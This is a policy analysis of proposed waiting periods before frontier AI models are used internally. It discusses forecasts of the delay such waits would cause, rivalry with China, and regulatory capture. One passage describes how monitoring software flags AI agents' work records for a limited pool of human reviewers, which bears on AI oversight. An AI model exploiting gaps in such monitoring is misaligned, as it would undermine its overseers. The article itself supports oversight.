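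The number of human reviewers also limits how much a waiting period can catch, as it does when code reviewers fall behind. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week and passes the 50 or so highest-priority ones to people. At that rate, people would read about 100 records during a 14-day wait and between 430 and 640 during a wait of 60 to 90 days. Software would have to catch almost everything else. A longer wait would help much more if the company also added reviewers, and Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work.

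### How much delay a wait would cause

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how far such measures would postpone two milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates for waits kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement:

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
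|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The group expects Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the January training run can use whatever improvements Anthropic's staff have found since November. The 14-day wait would postpone them longer because it would apply to every new model.

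Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock compare this with the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If the delay kept growing at the rate their two results imply, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months.

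These are forecasts from one model of a process nobody has yet observed, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. His figures for the longer wait also assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could perhaps avoid it by upgrading in small steps, unless the law counted the steps cumulatively.

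Critics who want a complete stop find 14 days absurdly short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help. He supposes that Claude might need six more generations once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

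Amodei replies that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits. He calls the 14-day wait a small first step. He also defends the training delay by citing what Anthropic did with the time, which included moving staff to security and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Outsiders can't tell from that number how serious the issues were, or how many Anthropic's staff would have found anyway. But it is a better measure of what the delay was meant to achieve than the 2 to 3 days, which is only an estimate of how much later dangerous capabilities arrive.

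The forecasts also leave out one purpose of a waiting period, which is to give evaluators a chance to find faults in a model before researchers use it to build another. A wait would do this even if it postponed superintelligence by only a month. The benefit depends on how many faults evaluators catch in that time, which nobody has measured. Anthropic could start by publishing what its staff found during each 14-day wait and how many faults they missed that surfaced later.

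### Rivals who don't wait

A company that waits alone risks falling behind. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that the American laboratories are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90. The Straits Times attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait would solve much of this problem within the United States.

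A waiting period would not bind developers in China. A delay of 126 days, Gould and Bostock's estimate, would use up between a third and two-thirds of a US lead of six to twelve months. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei responds that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that the United States can slow China in other ways, such as tighter controls on chip exports. In September, Amodei also proposed seeking an agreement with China on safety.

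Lifland thinks this underestimates the problem. He believes making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Their disagreement is mostly about how long safety research will take. The lead might cover a year or two of research, but if the research takes ten years, no domestic waiting period will be long enough.

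### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or trying to shape the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading developer drafts the law for its own industry. A large company can pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer, and export controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

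Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had supported regulation even though this led people to accuse the company of regulatory capture. Some details of his plan are hard to reconcile with that accusation. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which exempts most small firms. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

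People who don't work for the developers need to enforce the rules. Outsiders can't see which model a company's researchers are using on a given day, so enforcers need access to internal records. Amodei regards resident evaluators as the main way to verify such commitments and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. But Anthropic could redact METR's findings before publication. A law could let companies keep trade secrets from the public but require them to show the full evidence to the agency that can extend the wait.
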